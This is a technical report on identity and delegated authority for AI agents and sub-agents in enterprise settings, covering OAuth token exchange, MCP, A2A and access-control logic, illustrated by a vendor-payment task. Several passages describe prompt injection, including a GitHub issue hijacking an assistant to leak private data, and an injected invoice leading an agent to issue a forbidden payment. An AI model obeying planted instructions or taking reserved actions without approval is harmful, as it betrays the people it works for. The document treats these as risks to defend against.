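# Fractional identity and delegated authority: how sub-agents multiply access risk in enterprise deployments

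## Agents, sub-agents and the permissions they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to search records, write code, answer customers and prepare payments. Many agents now divide a task and hand the parts to other agents, which may hand them on again. Each agent needs access to something, such as a mailbox, a database or a payments system, and that access usually starts with a person who has it. South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (the standards body behind a common login protocol), that the challenges "multiply exponentially" once agents start agents of their own. The quotation is about difficulty; whether access and risk also multiply depends on which permissions each agent passes to the next.

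### How an agent works, and why it calls on others

South defines an agent as any identified and authorized software that uses a language model to interact with external resources. The interaction runs in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what inputs it takes. The model returns either an answer or a request to call one of the tools. If it returns a request, the software makes the call, adds the result to what the model has already read, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

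The tools are often thin wrappers around interfaces that the company already had, such as those for querying a database or sending an email. The software, not the model, accesses the database, using a credential. The permissions belong to that credential, and the model's output determines which of them are used. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the identity-software firm WSO2, Kalyanasundaram argues that agents differ from older automation here, because a conventional program performs a fixed function, while a single agent identity may attempt quite different actions from one run to the next.

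An *orchestrator* is the agent that receives a task, divides it and assigns the parts. A *sub-agent* works on one part. Developers split tasks partly because a model performs worse as irrelevant material builds up in its context, the text it reads before each reply. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that adds over 2,000 tokens of order history to its context when it looks up an order. (Tokens here are words or pieces of words, not the access tokens used as credentials.) A sub-agent can do the lookup in its own context and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Sub-agents can also work in parallel, which in Anthropic's experience improves thoroughness more than speed, and they can specialise. An agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose the right one, so developers give each sub-agent only a few.

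Sub-agents can also reduce costs. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, lists routing tasks to faster, cheaper models among their uses. But multi-agent systems use more tokens, which offsets some of the saving. In Anthropic's own testing, they typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company advises customers to start with the simplest approach that works, and this advice deserves some weight because Anthropic sells tokens.

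Limiting an agent's tools is good security as well as good engineering, because an agent cannot call a tool it does not have, although a general tool such as a command line can do the work of many others. But the limit has to be set explicitly. In Claude Code, a sub-agent whose definition lists no tools receives most of the tools available to the main conversation, including those that connect to outside systems, and it can start its own sub-agents up to a depth limit.

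### A batch of vendor payments

An ordinary finance task, slightly adapted from *MasDrift* (2026) by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, shows why those defaults matter. A finance employee tells an orchestrator to validate the pending vendor payments and prepare the batch, but to issue nothing until she approves. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents.

| Who | Part in the task | What the part needs |
|---|---|---|
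| Finance employee | Gives the instruction, then approves the batch or rejects it | Her own account at the payments system |
| Orchestrator | Divides the task, instructs the sub-agents, collects their results | The ability to start sub-agents and read what they return |
| Retrieval agent | Fetches the payment queue, the purchase orders and the records of what arrived | Read access to those records |
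| Anomaly agent | Compares the records and flags payments that look wrong | The retrieved records |
| Drafting agent | Writes the batch for the employee to review | Permission to create a draft |

The agents have tools for drafting a batch, issuing a payment, and posting it to the general ledger, the company's master record of its accounts. Issuing and posting are *reserved actions*, which the agents' tools allow but the employee has prohibited without her approval. Her own account may issue payments because that is part of her job.

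### The vocabulary of access

A *principal* is any person, agent or program that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. The employee is one, and each of the four agents can be one if the company gives it its own identity. *Authentication* establishes which principal is calling, and *authorization* determines what that principal may do. South points out that to authenticate an agent, the service has to verify both the software and the person behind it, including her intent to hand over the permissions.

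After logging in once, the caller receives an *access token*, a digital credential that it uses for later calls instead of a password. The token allows its holder to take certain actions, usually for a limited time. Its *scope* is the set of actions and resources it covers. The retrieval agent's token, for example, might allow it only to read the payment queue and its supporting records for an hour. Many access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. If the orchestrator copies its own bearer token to the drafting agent, the payments system receives a valid token with no sign that a different agent is calling.

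Programs that run unattended often log in through a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than to an employee. *Non-human identities* include agents with their own identities, service accounts, and the keys that programs use to call one another. Kalyanasundaram repeats an industry report's figure of roughly 144 non-human identities for every human identity in a company. Because the figure includes keys and accounts as well as agents, it is a fair indication of how many credentials a company has to manage, but a poor one of how many agents it runs.

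*Least privilege* is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, whose author is developing his own delegation protocol, gives the example of a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment. The bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money, and only the banking agent needs authority over the money. In the vendor-payment task, no agent needs that authority yet, because all three sub-agents could finish their parts without the power to pay anyone.

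A *policy enforcement point* applies a rule of that kind. It is a component outside the model, such as a gateway between the agents and the payments system, that intercepts each call and allows or blocks it. South distinguishes it from the policy decision point, the service that holds the rules and makes the decision that the enforcement point carries out.

The gateway's position outside the model matters because outsiders can interfere with what a model does. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used a malicious issue, a kind of bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub to hijack an AI assistant and make it leak data from the user's private repositories. A supplier's invoice could carry similar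 instructions, and an agent that validates payments will probably read invoices. A gateway with a rule against issuing payments blocks the call whatever the model has read, but someone has to set that rule.

### OAuth, MCP and A2A

Many connections between people, agents and tools rely on three open specifications. *OAuth* lets a person give an application limited access to her account at a service without giving it her password. She approves the application's request at an authorization server, which issues the application an access token, and the application presents that token to the service.

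The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A company puts an MCP server in front of a system such as its payments software, and an agent can then look up which tools the server offers and call them in a standard format.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent find another, hand it a task and follow the task's progress. The first agent receives a task ID, status updates and a card that describes the second agent. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the first agent cannot see the second agent's tools, memory or plan.

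Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately keeps agents opaque to one another because it is meant for agents from different vendors. As a result, the first agent cannot check directly whether the second has passed the work on. An orchestrator that starts its sub-agents inside one application, as Claude Code does, may not need A2A.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes its access control from OAuth. Under its authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an authorization server issues access tokens, the agent's MCP client makes requests on behalf of the resource's owner, and the MCP server accepts the tokens. MCP uses OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft on 16 August 2026, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against describing it as a finished standard. Its draft status may not matter much in practice, because OAuth 2.1 mostly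 consolidates good practice from the published version 2.0. Developers have not waited for the final version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, though this is the company's own figure and does not measure how many agents are in use.

A more practical limit is that these rules cover only the agent's call to the MCP server. They don't cover how the server then logs in to the payments software behind it, and in October 2025 South found that this often relied on custom arrangements. So the drafting agent might present a narrow, correct token to an MCP server that then uses a much more powerful credential of its own.

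### What the employee may do and what she has asked for

Suppose the drafting agent calls the tool that issues a payment, the one thing the employee told it not to do. It might do this because it read an injected line, or because issuing is the usual next step after drafting. If the call arrives with the employee's full authority, the payments system checks whether her account may issue payments. It may, so the money goes out even though authentication and authorization both worked.

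The company has recorded her permission in the payments system. The limit on what she has asked for initially exists only in a sentence she typed to the orchestrator, and it does not reach the payments system unless somebody builds a way to send it there. This gap hardly exists with ordinary software. When she presses the "Issue" button herself, the click is both the decision and the request, and South describes such inputs as "a clear, auditable grant of intent". A model has to interpret a typed sentence before acting on it, and here more than one model does so, because the orchestrator restates the instruction for the sub-agents, which act on the restatement.

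The opposite mismatch, in which a request exceeds the person's permissions, is easier to handle. If her account could not issue payments, the system would refuse the call however the agents interpreted her instruction, provided they used her authority rather than that of a more powerful service account.

Her limit also changes over time. She wants the vendors paid, but only after she has seen the batch. Her approval makes it legitimate to issue that batch, but not any payment an agent adds to it later. If the company sets the agents' permissions only at the start of the task, they will be either too broad before she approves the batch or too narrow afterwards.

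In this example, authority passes from the employee to the orchestrator, then to the drafting agent, and then to the payments system. Each step is a *hop* in a *delegation chain*, and each hop raises the questions of who is acting, with what authority, and what the record will contain. The first question is hard to answer because the drafting agent made the call for the employee, on the orchestrator's instruction, with a token that might name any of them. *Fractional identity* is the condition in which no single identity accounts for an action.

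Establishing an agent's identity does not determine its permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to each agent. The drafting agent could have its own properly established identity and still have all the permissions of the employee's account, or it could have a narrower token that the orchestrator obtained through token exchange, an OAuth procedure for swapping one token for another.

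South reports that services often log an agent's call in the same way as the user's own. If an agent sends a payment before the employee has reviewed the batch, the payments log may well show only her name.

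## Whose identity an agent acts under

If the payments log shows only the employee's name, an investigator can tell whose permissions the system checked, but not which agent made the call or whether the employee asked for it. *Fractional identity* has no settled definition, but in a case like this, four things each supply part of the answer.

The finance employee is the person who authorised the work. The registered agent is an entry in the company's directory with a name such as "vendor-payment drafter", a set of permissions and an owner, and it does nothing until somebody starts it. The running instance is the copy that started at 10:04, read a particular set of invoices and called the payments system. The credential sent with the call may identify the person, the agent or the instance, or only a service account that several programs share.

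Suppose two instances of the drafting agent run on the same morning, and only one reads an invoice with an injected instruction. The person, the registered agent and the credential are the same for both, so an investigator can't use them to find the instance that went wrong.

South warns of "identity fragmentation", in which vendors might each build their own incompatible identity system for agents. This is a different problem despite the similar name, because a company with one well-run directory would avoid it and could still have the two drafting agents above.

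In *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Saucier calls "the user" too crude a category and separates the subject (the entity identified), the controller (who has authority over its identifier and keys), the operator (who runs it) and the beneficiary (for whom it acts). In his example of a procurement agent, the agent is the subject, the company controls it, a department may operate it, and the beneficiary may be another department or a client. This division helps assign responsibility, but it is less useful to a payments system deciding whether to allow a single call, because the employee who gave the instruction may be neither the operator nor the beneficiary.

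### Acting as the employee, as itself, or for her

Suppose again that the drafting agent tries to issue a payment before the employee has approved the batch. The result depends on whose identity the company has attached to the call.

Under *impersonation*, the agent uses the employee's session or token, and the payments system identifies the agent as her. All her permissions apply, so the payment goes out. She can revoke the access by ending the session, and an administrator can suspend her account, but if she and the agent share one credential, neither she nor the administrator can cut off the agent without cutting her off too. Snowflake's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026), a data-platform vendor's case for a new identity model, points out that when an agent inherits all of a user's permissions, anyone who compromises the agent also compromises the user. Impersonation is still used because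 it is easy. The payments system already has an account for her, and the agent cannot do anything she could not.

The company can instead give the drafting agent its own identity. The payments system then checks the permissions an administrator granted the agent. If the agent is only allowed to create drafts, the system refuses the payment, however the orchestrator worded the instruction. An administrator can revoke the agent's access in one place, while the employee can do little except stop using the agent.

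When an agent acts under its own identity, the link to the person who made the request is lost. A warehouse clerk who can message the agent can have it draft a payment batch, even though his own account can't open the payments system, because that system receives the same call whoever asked. Security writers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

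Under *delegation*, the credential identifies both the employee and the agent, and the payments system can check either one or the pair. The employee or an administrator can withdraw the agent's authority to act for her, and an administrator can disable the agent for everyone, in both cases without affecting the employee's own login.

Delegation can still fail in several ways. If a service reads only the employee's name from the token, the agent is again impersonating her. An agent that starts itself at night has no obvious person to act for. The token also shows only that the employee authorised the agent, not that she authorised a particular payment. If both of them may issue payments, one she never approved can go through with both identities correctly recorded.

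South wants delegation to replace impersonation, and Snowflake's principle for agents that act for users is "delegation, not impersonation." Neither measured the effect of this change. The accountability argument for delegation is still good, but naming both the user and the agent on a token does not determine whose permissions apply.

### Intersection and union

Let U be the set of actions the employee's account allows, and A the set the drafting agent's account allows. Suppose an administrator once gave the agent permission to change vendors' bank details, for another task.

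| Action | Employee (U) | Drafting agent (A) | Both must allow it (U ∩ A) | Either may allow it (U ∪ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payment records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue a payment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Change a vendor's bank details | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The intersection allows only the two actions the drafting agent needs. The union allows all four and, more seriously, combines the power to pay vendors with the power to change their bank details. Neither the employee nor the agent has both powers, and companies usually keep them separate because anyone with both can redirect a payment to themselves.

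Few companies would deliberately give an agent both its own permissions and the user's, but they can do so by accident when the agent holds two credentials and its software picks one for each call. In its documentation for Entra, its directory of corporate accounts, Microsoft advises developers whose agents work both alone and for users to implement both login procedures and choose the token based on the operation. In an example design from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an agent queries internal documents under its own role, with filters on the results, and exchanges the user's token when it needs outside data. Switching credentials this way is reasonable if the software selects the right one and the filters hold. But although each call uses one set of permissions, the agent can use both over a whole run, and a malicious invoice may influence which tool the model requests next.

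GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, limits an agent in its product to the permissions that both its service account and the human user who made the request hold. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that combines the two identities. GitLab's *Draft*, a proof of concept, expresses the rule as two permission checks joined by "and", explicitly as an alternative to impersonating the user. Scheduled automations are an exception because they run with no human user.

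The intersection restricts the agent only if A lacks some permission in U. If an administrator gives the drafting agent every permission that any employee might need, then A contains U, and U ∩ A equals U. The agent again has all the employee's permissions, although the call now identifies both of them. The intersection also can't express her instruction to wait for approval, because neither account records it.

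### Compound principals

Checking a pair of principals is an old idea. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, set out a logic for it in 1993, in which the delegates were typically machines. For example, when a user logs in at a workstation and the workstation requests her files from a file server, the server has to decide whether to trust the user, the workstation or some combination of them.

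In the logic, a principal "says" a statement, which may be a request. For each request, the service keeps an access control list of the principals it trusts to make it. Three relations between principals cover most of what an agent does.

- **Speaks for**, written A ⇒ B. Whatever A says counts as if B had said it. If the agent speaks for the employee, the payments system treats every request from the agent as hers. This is impersonation, or in the paper's terms the delegation of all powers.
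- **Quoting**, written B|A. B says that A says something. The agent reports a request from the employee, with no proof that she delegated anything.
- **Acting for**, written B *for* A. B quotes A, and there is also proof that A delegated to B.

Abadi and colleagues define "for" by imagining a delegation server, D, that certifies delegations. B *for* A means (B ∧ D)|A, where ∧ means that both principals make the statement and | means that they are quoting A. When the employee (A) delegates to the agent (B), she declares in effect that whenever the agent quotes her, D quotes her too, so the agent's statement has D's backing. D does not have to exist, and Abadi and colleagues remark that a fictional server may be preferable because nobody can attack it.

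A request to create a draft would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends a signed message that the employee asks for the draft. The payments system now has (agent|employee) *says* "create the draft".
2. The agent also presents a certificate, signed by the employee, that makes it her delegate.
3. From the two together, the system derives (agent *for* employee) *says* "create the draft".
4. The system looks for "agent *for* employee" on the list for that request, and creates the draft if it finds the entry.

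So the agent acting for the employee is a principal in its own right, with permissions that may differ from the employee's and from those the agent has when acting alone. Abadi and colleagues give two examples. A file server may refuse access to a workstation known to be malicious, even when a legitimate user has logged in there. It may also let a trusted machine read a file that the user may only run, on the assumption that the machine will not show her the contents. The machine then has more access than the user it acts for, which the intersection of their permissions would not allow. Abadi and colleagues write that "the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention", so a company that takes the intersection is choosing a policy rather than following a requirement of delegation itself.

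The theory also covers chains of delegation. When the orchestrator passes work to a drafting agent, the requester becomes drafting agent *for* (orchestrator *for* employee). Deciding requests in the general version of the logic takes exponential time, so Abadi and colleagues give a restricted version with a simpler algorithm, in which a chain matches an entry on the access list only if the two have the same length. An entry that admits the orchestrator acting for the employee therefore doesn't admit a sub-agent that the orchestrator delegates to, unless whoever wrote the list explicitly allowed repetition. This seems the right default for agents that start other agents.

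Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994) built an authentication system with roles and delegations, and reported in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* that it was efficient enough for a substantial community of users.

The theory's assumptions about the delegate matter more when the delegate is a language model. None of the four steps above checks that the employee asked for the draft. Under the definition of "for", the delegate may do some checking that the request is reasonable, but once the employee has delegated, the agent's statement that it is acting for her is enough. Relying on that statement is a modest assumption when the delegate is a workstation that reliably passes on what its user typed, and the paper lists trustworthy hardware and system software among the essentials of security.

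A drafting agent writes the quotation itself, from the orchestrator's restatement and whatever else it has read. If the agent is a properly certified delegate, "The employee asks to issue the payment" is a valid quotation even if the employee asked for the opposite.

In the calculus, a principal can limit the damage by adopting a weaker *role* before delegating, and the delegate cannot recover the principal's full powers from that role. The employee could delegate as a preparer of payments and keep the power to issue them for herself. But somebody has to define that role and add it to the access lists before she types her instruction.

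### What the cloud providers give an agent

Microsoft, AWS and Google all offer agents an identity of their own and a way to act for a user. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* distinguishes autonomous access, where the agent uses rights granted to it, from delegated access, where it uses the user's rights and the user controls which ones it receives. Some older systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft also lets a company pair an agent with a special user account that can have a mailbox and a calendar. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary employee accounts, partly because access policies written for humans do not apply correctly to agents.

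AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* treats an agent as a *workload*, the company's general category for running software. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* covers agents that act for nobody in particular. For agents that act for a person, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announces a narrower token, intended for one target service, that carries the identities of both agent and user. AWS's credential vault goes further and very nearly treats "agent *for* user" as a principal. According to AWS's *Identity terminology*, only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can use it.

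Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a cryptographic identity for each agent. The agent can act on its own authority or on a user's, and when it acts on a user's, the logs show both identities. Google also binds the agent's access tokens for Google Cloud services to a certificate that the agent holds, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it elsewhere.

The word "impersonate" causes confusion in these documents. Google promises that nobody can impersonate an agent identity, while Microsoft describes a component that has permission to impersonate one. Both companies use the word to mean taking on the agent's identity, not the user's.

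### Short-lived agents and identical copies

The anomaly agent in the payment task might exist for twenty seconds, so it would be odd to set up an account for it as if it were a new employee. Microsoft designed its agent identities for such cases, where an agent may exist for minutes and a company may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The company creates agent identities from a template called a *blueprint*. The blueprint holds the credential and obtains tokens for all of the identities, which have no credentials of their own.

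This makes it practical to have many identities, but they all depend on the blueprint's credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an outside review of the product, notes that compromising those credentials may affect every agent identity created from the blueprint. Giving the anomaly agent a separate identity therefore limits what it can do by mistake and shows which agent acted, but it does not limit the damage if someone steals the blueprint's credentials.

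Google derives an agent's identity from the resource that hosts it. If the orchestrator starts the anomaly agent inside its own process, the two would presumably share one identity, and a company would have to host them separately to tell them apart. Fractional identity can therefore occur even in a careful deployment, with the orchestrator registered as the agent while a different instance does the work.

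If a company deletes an agent on Google Cloud and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement is a new principal with none of the old permissions, even though it would behave like the original. An agent can also keep its identity while its behavior changes. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes an agent as an assembly of replaceable parts, including its model, instructions, memory and tool permissions, and changing any of these may change what the agent does. Copying an agent also takes almost no effort. The paper concludes that reputation systems, which attach a track record to a name, cannot work for such agents.

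Access control requires less specific identification than reputation does. The payments system has to determine which permissions apply to a call, and identifying the registered agent is usually enough for that. If two instances of the drafting agent have the same permissions, confusing them does no harm at that moment, but it does later, when an investigator has to find the instance that read the bad invoice.

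### One agent for a whole channel

An agent that serves several people at once is a harder case because there may be no right answer about whose permissions apply. In October 2025, South found no popular protocol that supported shared agents, since OAuth's designers built it for individual users.

Anthropic has since released Claude Tag, an assistant that works in Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that in a channel Claude uses its own accounts, which an administrator sets up. The administrator also decides which code repositories, databases and other tools Claude may use in each channel, and everyone in the channel gets the same access. A channel member who has no access to a repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, if the administrator has allowed Claude to do so in that channel, an arrangement Anthropic itself calls unusual.

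The channel's Claude has a single set of permissions, C. If a member's own account has permissions U, joining the channel gives her access to U ∪ C, with Claude carrying out anything that is only in C.

Claude Tag also separates all four parts of an identity. The registered agent belongs to the channel, and Anthropic's *Identity token reference* explains that deleting and recreating a channel produces a new agent with a new ID. (The product is in public beta, and Anthropic's pages don't quite agree about public channels. In the announcement they share one identity, while the token reference assigns each agent to a single channel.) The running instance is a session attached to one Slack thread. Anyone in the channel can continue the session by replying, so the person giving instructions can change during a task. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, a proxy outside the session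 attaches the credential to each approved request, and the model never receives it. The signed tokens that Claude presents to connected cloud systems don't identify the person who asked.

Anthropic cites two main reasons for giving agents their own identities. Agents increasingly work when nobody is present, scheduling tasks for later and responding to events after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions would always be right. Anthropic also describes two benefits. Because the agent uses no employee's credentials, people in a shared channel cannot use it to reach someone's private documents. And revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere, although a token it already has can work for up to ten more minutes.

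PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* argues for the opposite model, in which the agent always uses the permissions of whoever is directing it. PromptQL sells that model, but its objections are substantial. People join a channel to take part in a conversation, and nobody checks whether they should have access to the systems behind it. Tenable, a security company, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's own documentation that if anyone may join a public channel, anyone can in effect use whatever the channel's Claude can reach. Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels and limiting each channel's profile to what its least-privileged member should have. This advice is in tension with its observation that the teams who get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start.

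PromptQL replies that unattended jobs can run under their authors' identities, since every scheduled job has an author. That works while the author stays in the same position. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the job has to stop or be reassigned to someone else. Stopping it is probably right for access control, but a finance department might object if the job is the nightly reconciliation.

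Per-user authority can also expose data in shared channels. If the finance employee asks a question in one, and the agent uses her permissions to find the answer and posts it there, the warehouse clerk can read it. PromptQL's agent retrieves only what the acting user may see, which keeps the clerk's own requests from returning too much but does not by itself keep him from seeing her answers. Under Anthropic's model, the agent could not have opened her private files. The choice depends partly on whether a company is more worried about a junior member getting data through the agent or a senior member's data reaching others in the channel.

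Anthropic avoids the choice in direct messages, where Claude runs on the user's own account with her credentials and proposes code changes under her name. For channels, it plans an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's profile and the requesting user's permissions allowed it. This intersection would stop a member from using Claude to read a repository that she cannot open herself. It would also end the predictability that Anthropic now advertises, because what Claude could do would depend on who asked. A scheduled task with no requesting user would still have only one set of permissions to check, as in GitLab's exception, unless Anthropic attached the identity of the task's author to it.

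## How authority is passed from one agent to the next

When the orchestrator gives the drafting agent its part of the payment task, it also has to pass on some authority. It can copy its own access token to the drafting agent, or the drafting agent can get a new one. The standard way to get a new one is *token exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693. Jones and colleagues had ordinary web services in mind. In their main example, a service has to call a second service to answer a user's request.

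### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the employee has signed in, and the orchestrator holds a token from the company's authorization server that lets it read payment records, create drafts and issue payments on her behalf. The orchestrator exchanges this token for one meant for the drafting agent, and sends the new token with its instruction. The payments system should reject a token meant for another recipient, so the drafting agent exchanges the token it received for one meant for the payments system.

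1. The drafting agent sends a request to the authorization server. It has to include the token it received from the orchestrator, called the *subject token*, which represents the person it is acting for. It can add an *actor token*, which identifies the drafting agent itself, and it can specify the service it wants to call and the scope it wants there. Here it asks for permission to create drafts at the payments system.
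2. The authorization server checks the request. It has to validate each token by the rules for that kind of token, and it has to refuse if either one is invalid or if the exchange breaks the company's policy. The company can also make the server authenticate the agent. Without that step, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.
3. If the request passes, the server returns a new token. It has to state the new token's scope if this differs from the scope the agent asked for.
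4. The drafting agent sends the new token with its call to the payments system. The old tokens normally stay valid.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1794996000,
  "scope": "payments.draft",
  "sub": "finance-employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "drafting-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
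    }
  }
}
```

Each named entry is a *claim*. The first three give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, and its expiry time in seconds since 1970. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies the employee. The outer `act` (actor) claim identifies the drafting agent, which is acting for her now, and the nested `act` claim identifies the orchestrator, which acted for her before. A longer chain would have more nested claims, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

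A further claim, `may_act`, identifies who may act next rather than who has already acted. If the token that the orchestrator passed on contains `"may_act": {"sub": "drafting-agent"}`, the authorization server can use the claim to confirm that the drafting agent is entitled to take over. The standard allows this check but does not require it. The claim also cannot specify what the agent may do.

### What the standard leaves to the company

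The example token covers only drafts because the drafting agent asked for that scope and the server agreed. RFC 8693 does not automatically narrow the scope at each hop. The agent may leave the scope out of its request. No rule requires the server to compare the new token's scope with the old one's, or stops it from issuing a broader one. Jones and colleagues note that a new token might have a narrower scope, and their security advice only suggests using scope to limit abuse. In both complete examples in their appendix, the new token has the same scopes as the old one.

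An agent can also accidentally request more access than it needs. Under the standard, a request for "read" and "write" at two services covers both permissions at both services. An agent that only needs to read the general ledger and write to the payments system should make a separate exchange for each.

The new token can also outlast the old one. According to the timestamps in the appendix's delegation example, a client exchanges a token with 50 seconds left for one that lasts an hour. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the employee withdraws the orchestrator's access, the drafting agent's token may therefore keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

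Jones and colleagues left these gaps deliberately, because they set out to standardise a request and a response and leave policy to each deployment. Scope names mean different things at different services, so a general rule for comparing them would be hard to write. A company can still program its authorization server to issue only the permissions that the employee, the agent and the presented token all allow. But the narrowing then comes from the company's own rule, and two products that both support RFC 8693 may behave quite differently. Capability tokens instead build the narrowing into the token itself.

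The standard is much stricter about the chain's history. The payments system must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". So the payments system may not refuse a draft because the orchestrator appears in the nested claim, even if the company has reason to distrust it. Under the calculus of Abadi and colleagues, however, the payments system could treat a request that came through the orchestrator differently from one the employee delegated directly.

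A company that wants such a rule can apply it at the authorization server. When the drafting agent requests its token, the token it presents still lists the orchestrator as the current actor, so the server can refuse the handoff before any call reaches the payments system.

The nested claims also record only the earlier actors' identities, so the finished token doesn't show what scope the orchestrator had or whether the authority narrowed along the way. Even this record is optional, because the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that identifies more than one party. In the appendix, an exchange without an actor token produces impersonation, in which the new token names the employee as the subject and lists no actor. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes an "on-behalf-of" variant in which the agent's own client credential replaces the actor token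 and the new token still identifies both the employee and the agent.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating an actor chain across successive token exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it or has only the agents' declaration of it.

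### Three shortcuts

Token exchange requires the company to have an authorization server that supports it, and every handoff adds a request. There are easier ways to give the drafting agent access to the payments system.

The orchestrator can forward the employee's token to every sub-agent. In the payment task, this lets all three issue payments, though none needs to. Because this is impersonation, the payments system cannot distinguish the callers, and the company cannot cut off just one of them. Three more programs also hold a token that attackers could steal. *Secure by design* (Bradbury, 2026) describes incidents in which attackers stole long-lived or replayable tokens from one application and reused them to enter dozens, sometimes hundreds, of other companies' environments. Bradbury is the security chief of Okta, which sells a remedy. His cases concern integrations between applications,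 not chains of agents, but a copied token is exposed in much the same way.

Forwarding a token does less harm when the token is narrow. If the retrieval agent receives a copy of a token that only grants read access to the payment queue for an hour, the main problem is that the log won't show which agent used it.

The drafting agent can instead log in as itself and get a token with its own name as the subject. The company can make this token as narrow as it likes, and the log will show which agent called. But the token has no link to the employee, so withdrawing her access doesn't affect the agent. The agent could name her in its request, but without proof that she delegated anything, this would only be what Abadi and colleagues call quoting.

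A standing service account also doesn't identify the employee, and its permissions aren't tied to the task. The account needs every permission the drafting agent might use on any job, and it keeps them after the batch is finished. If several programs share the account, the log doesn't identify the agent either. *AI Identity* argues that replaying the user's token and relying on broad static keys both destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. Storing the key in a vault and giving the agent only a reference to it makes theft harder but doesn't narrow the account's permissions.

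Even so, standing credentials are probably common. Zuplo, which sells a gateway for agent traffic, claims that most agents that companies are now connecting to their tools use a fixed key in a configuration file. This is a vendor's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a fixed key is easy to set up and an unattended nightly job may have no user's token to exchange.

### Crossing a company boundary

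So far, one authorization server has issued every token. Suppose the company pays its vendors through an outside payments provider that runs its own authorization server. The provider has no reason to accept the company's tokens, and the two may not share an *identity provider*, the service that manages accounts and logins.

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, extend token exchange to this case:

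1. The drafting agent finds the provider's authorization server, from published metadata or a fixed list.
2. It presents its current token to the company's own authorization server and asks for an *authorization grant* addressed to the provider's server.
3. The company's server checks the request and returns the grant, a signed statement that the payments system itself would not accept.
4. The agent presents the grant to the provider's authorization server.
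5. That server verifies the signature, works out which of its own accounts belongs to the employee, and issues an access token.
6. The agent uses this token to call the provider's payments system.

If the provider also relies on a bank, the same steps can repeat at that boundary. The companies don't need a shared identity provider, but each receiving server has to trust the sending one, usually because an administrator has configured it to accept the sender's signing keys. Chaining therefore does not help an agent start using an unfamiliar supplier's system.

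Under the draft, but not under RFC 8693, authorization servers "need to verify" that the requested scopes are no more privileged than those of the token presented. This would stop an agent from turning read access at the company into write access at the provider. But the draft defines no format for the permissions that cross the boundary. The company's "prepare a batch" permission may have no exact equivalent at the provider, so somebody has to decide which of the provider's scopes count as more privileged.

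Both authorization servers may also add, remove or change claims. One reason is that the employee may have different usernames at the two companies, and another is privacy. In one of the draft's examples, a financial institution tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but leaves out her account type. The company's server may likewise leave out the names of its agents, in which case an investigator would need both companies' logs to reconstruct the chain.

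In one of the draft's use cases, services consider intermediaries when they decide on a request. Nested `act` claims seem unable to support this, because RFC 8693 forbids using earlier actors in access decisions.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the provider's server not to issue refresh tokens, which an agent can use to get new access tokens without another grant. With a refresh token, the agent could keep renewing its access after the employee had logged out or the company had revoked her permission. The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who stole it could use it. To guard against theft, the draft recommends short lifetimes, single use or client authentication.

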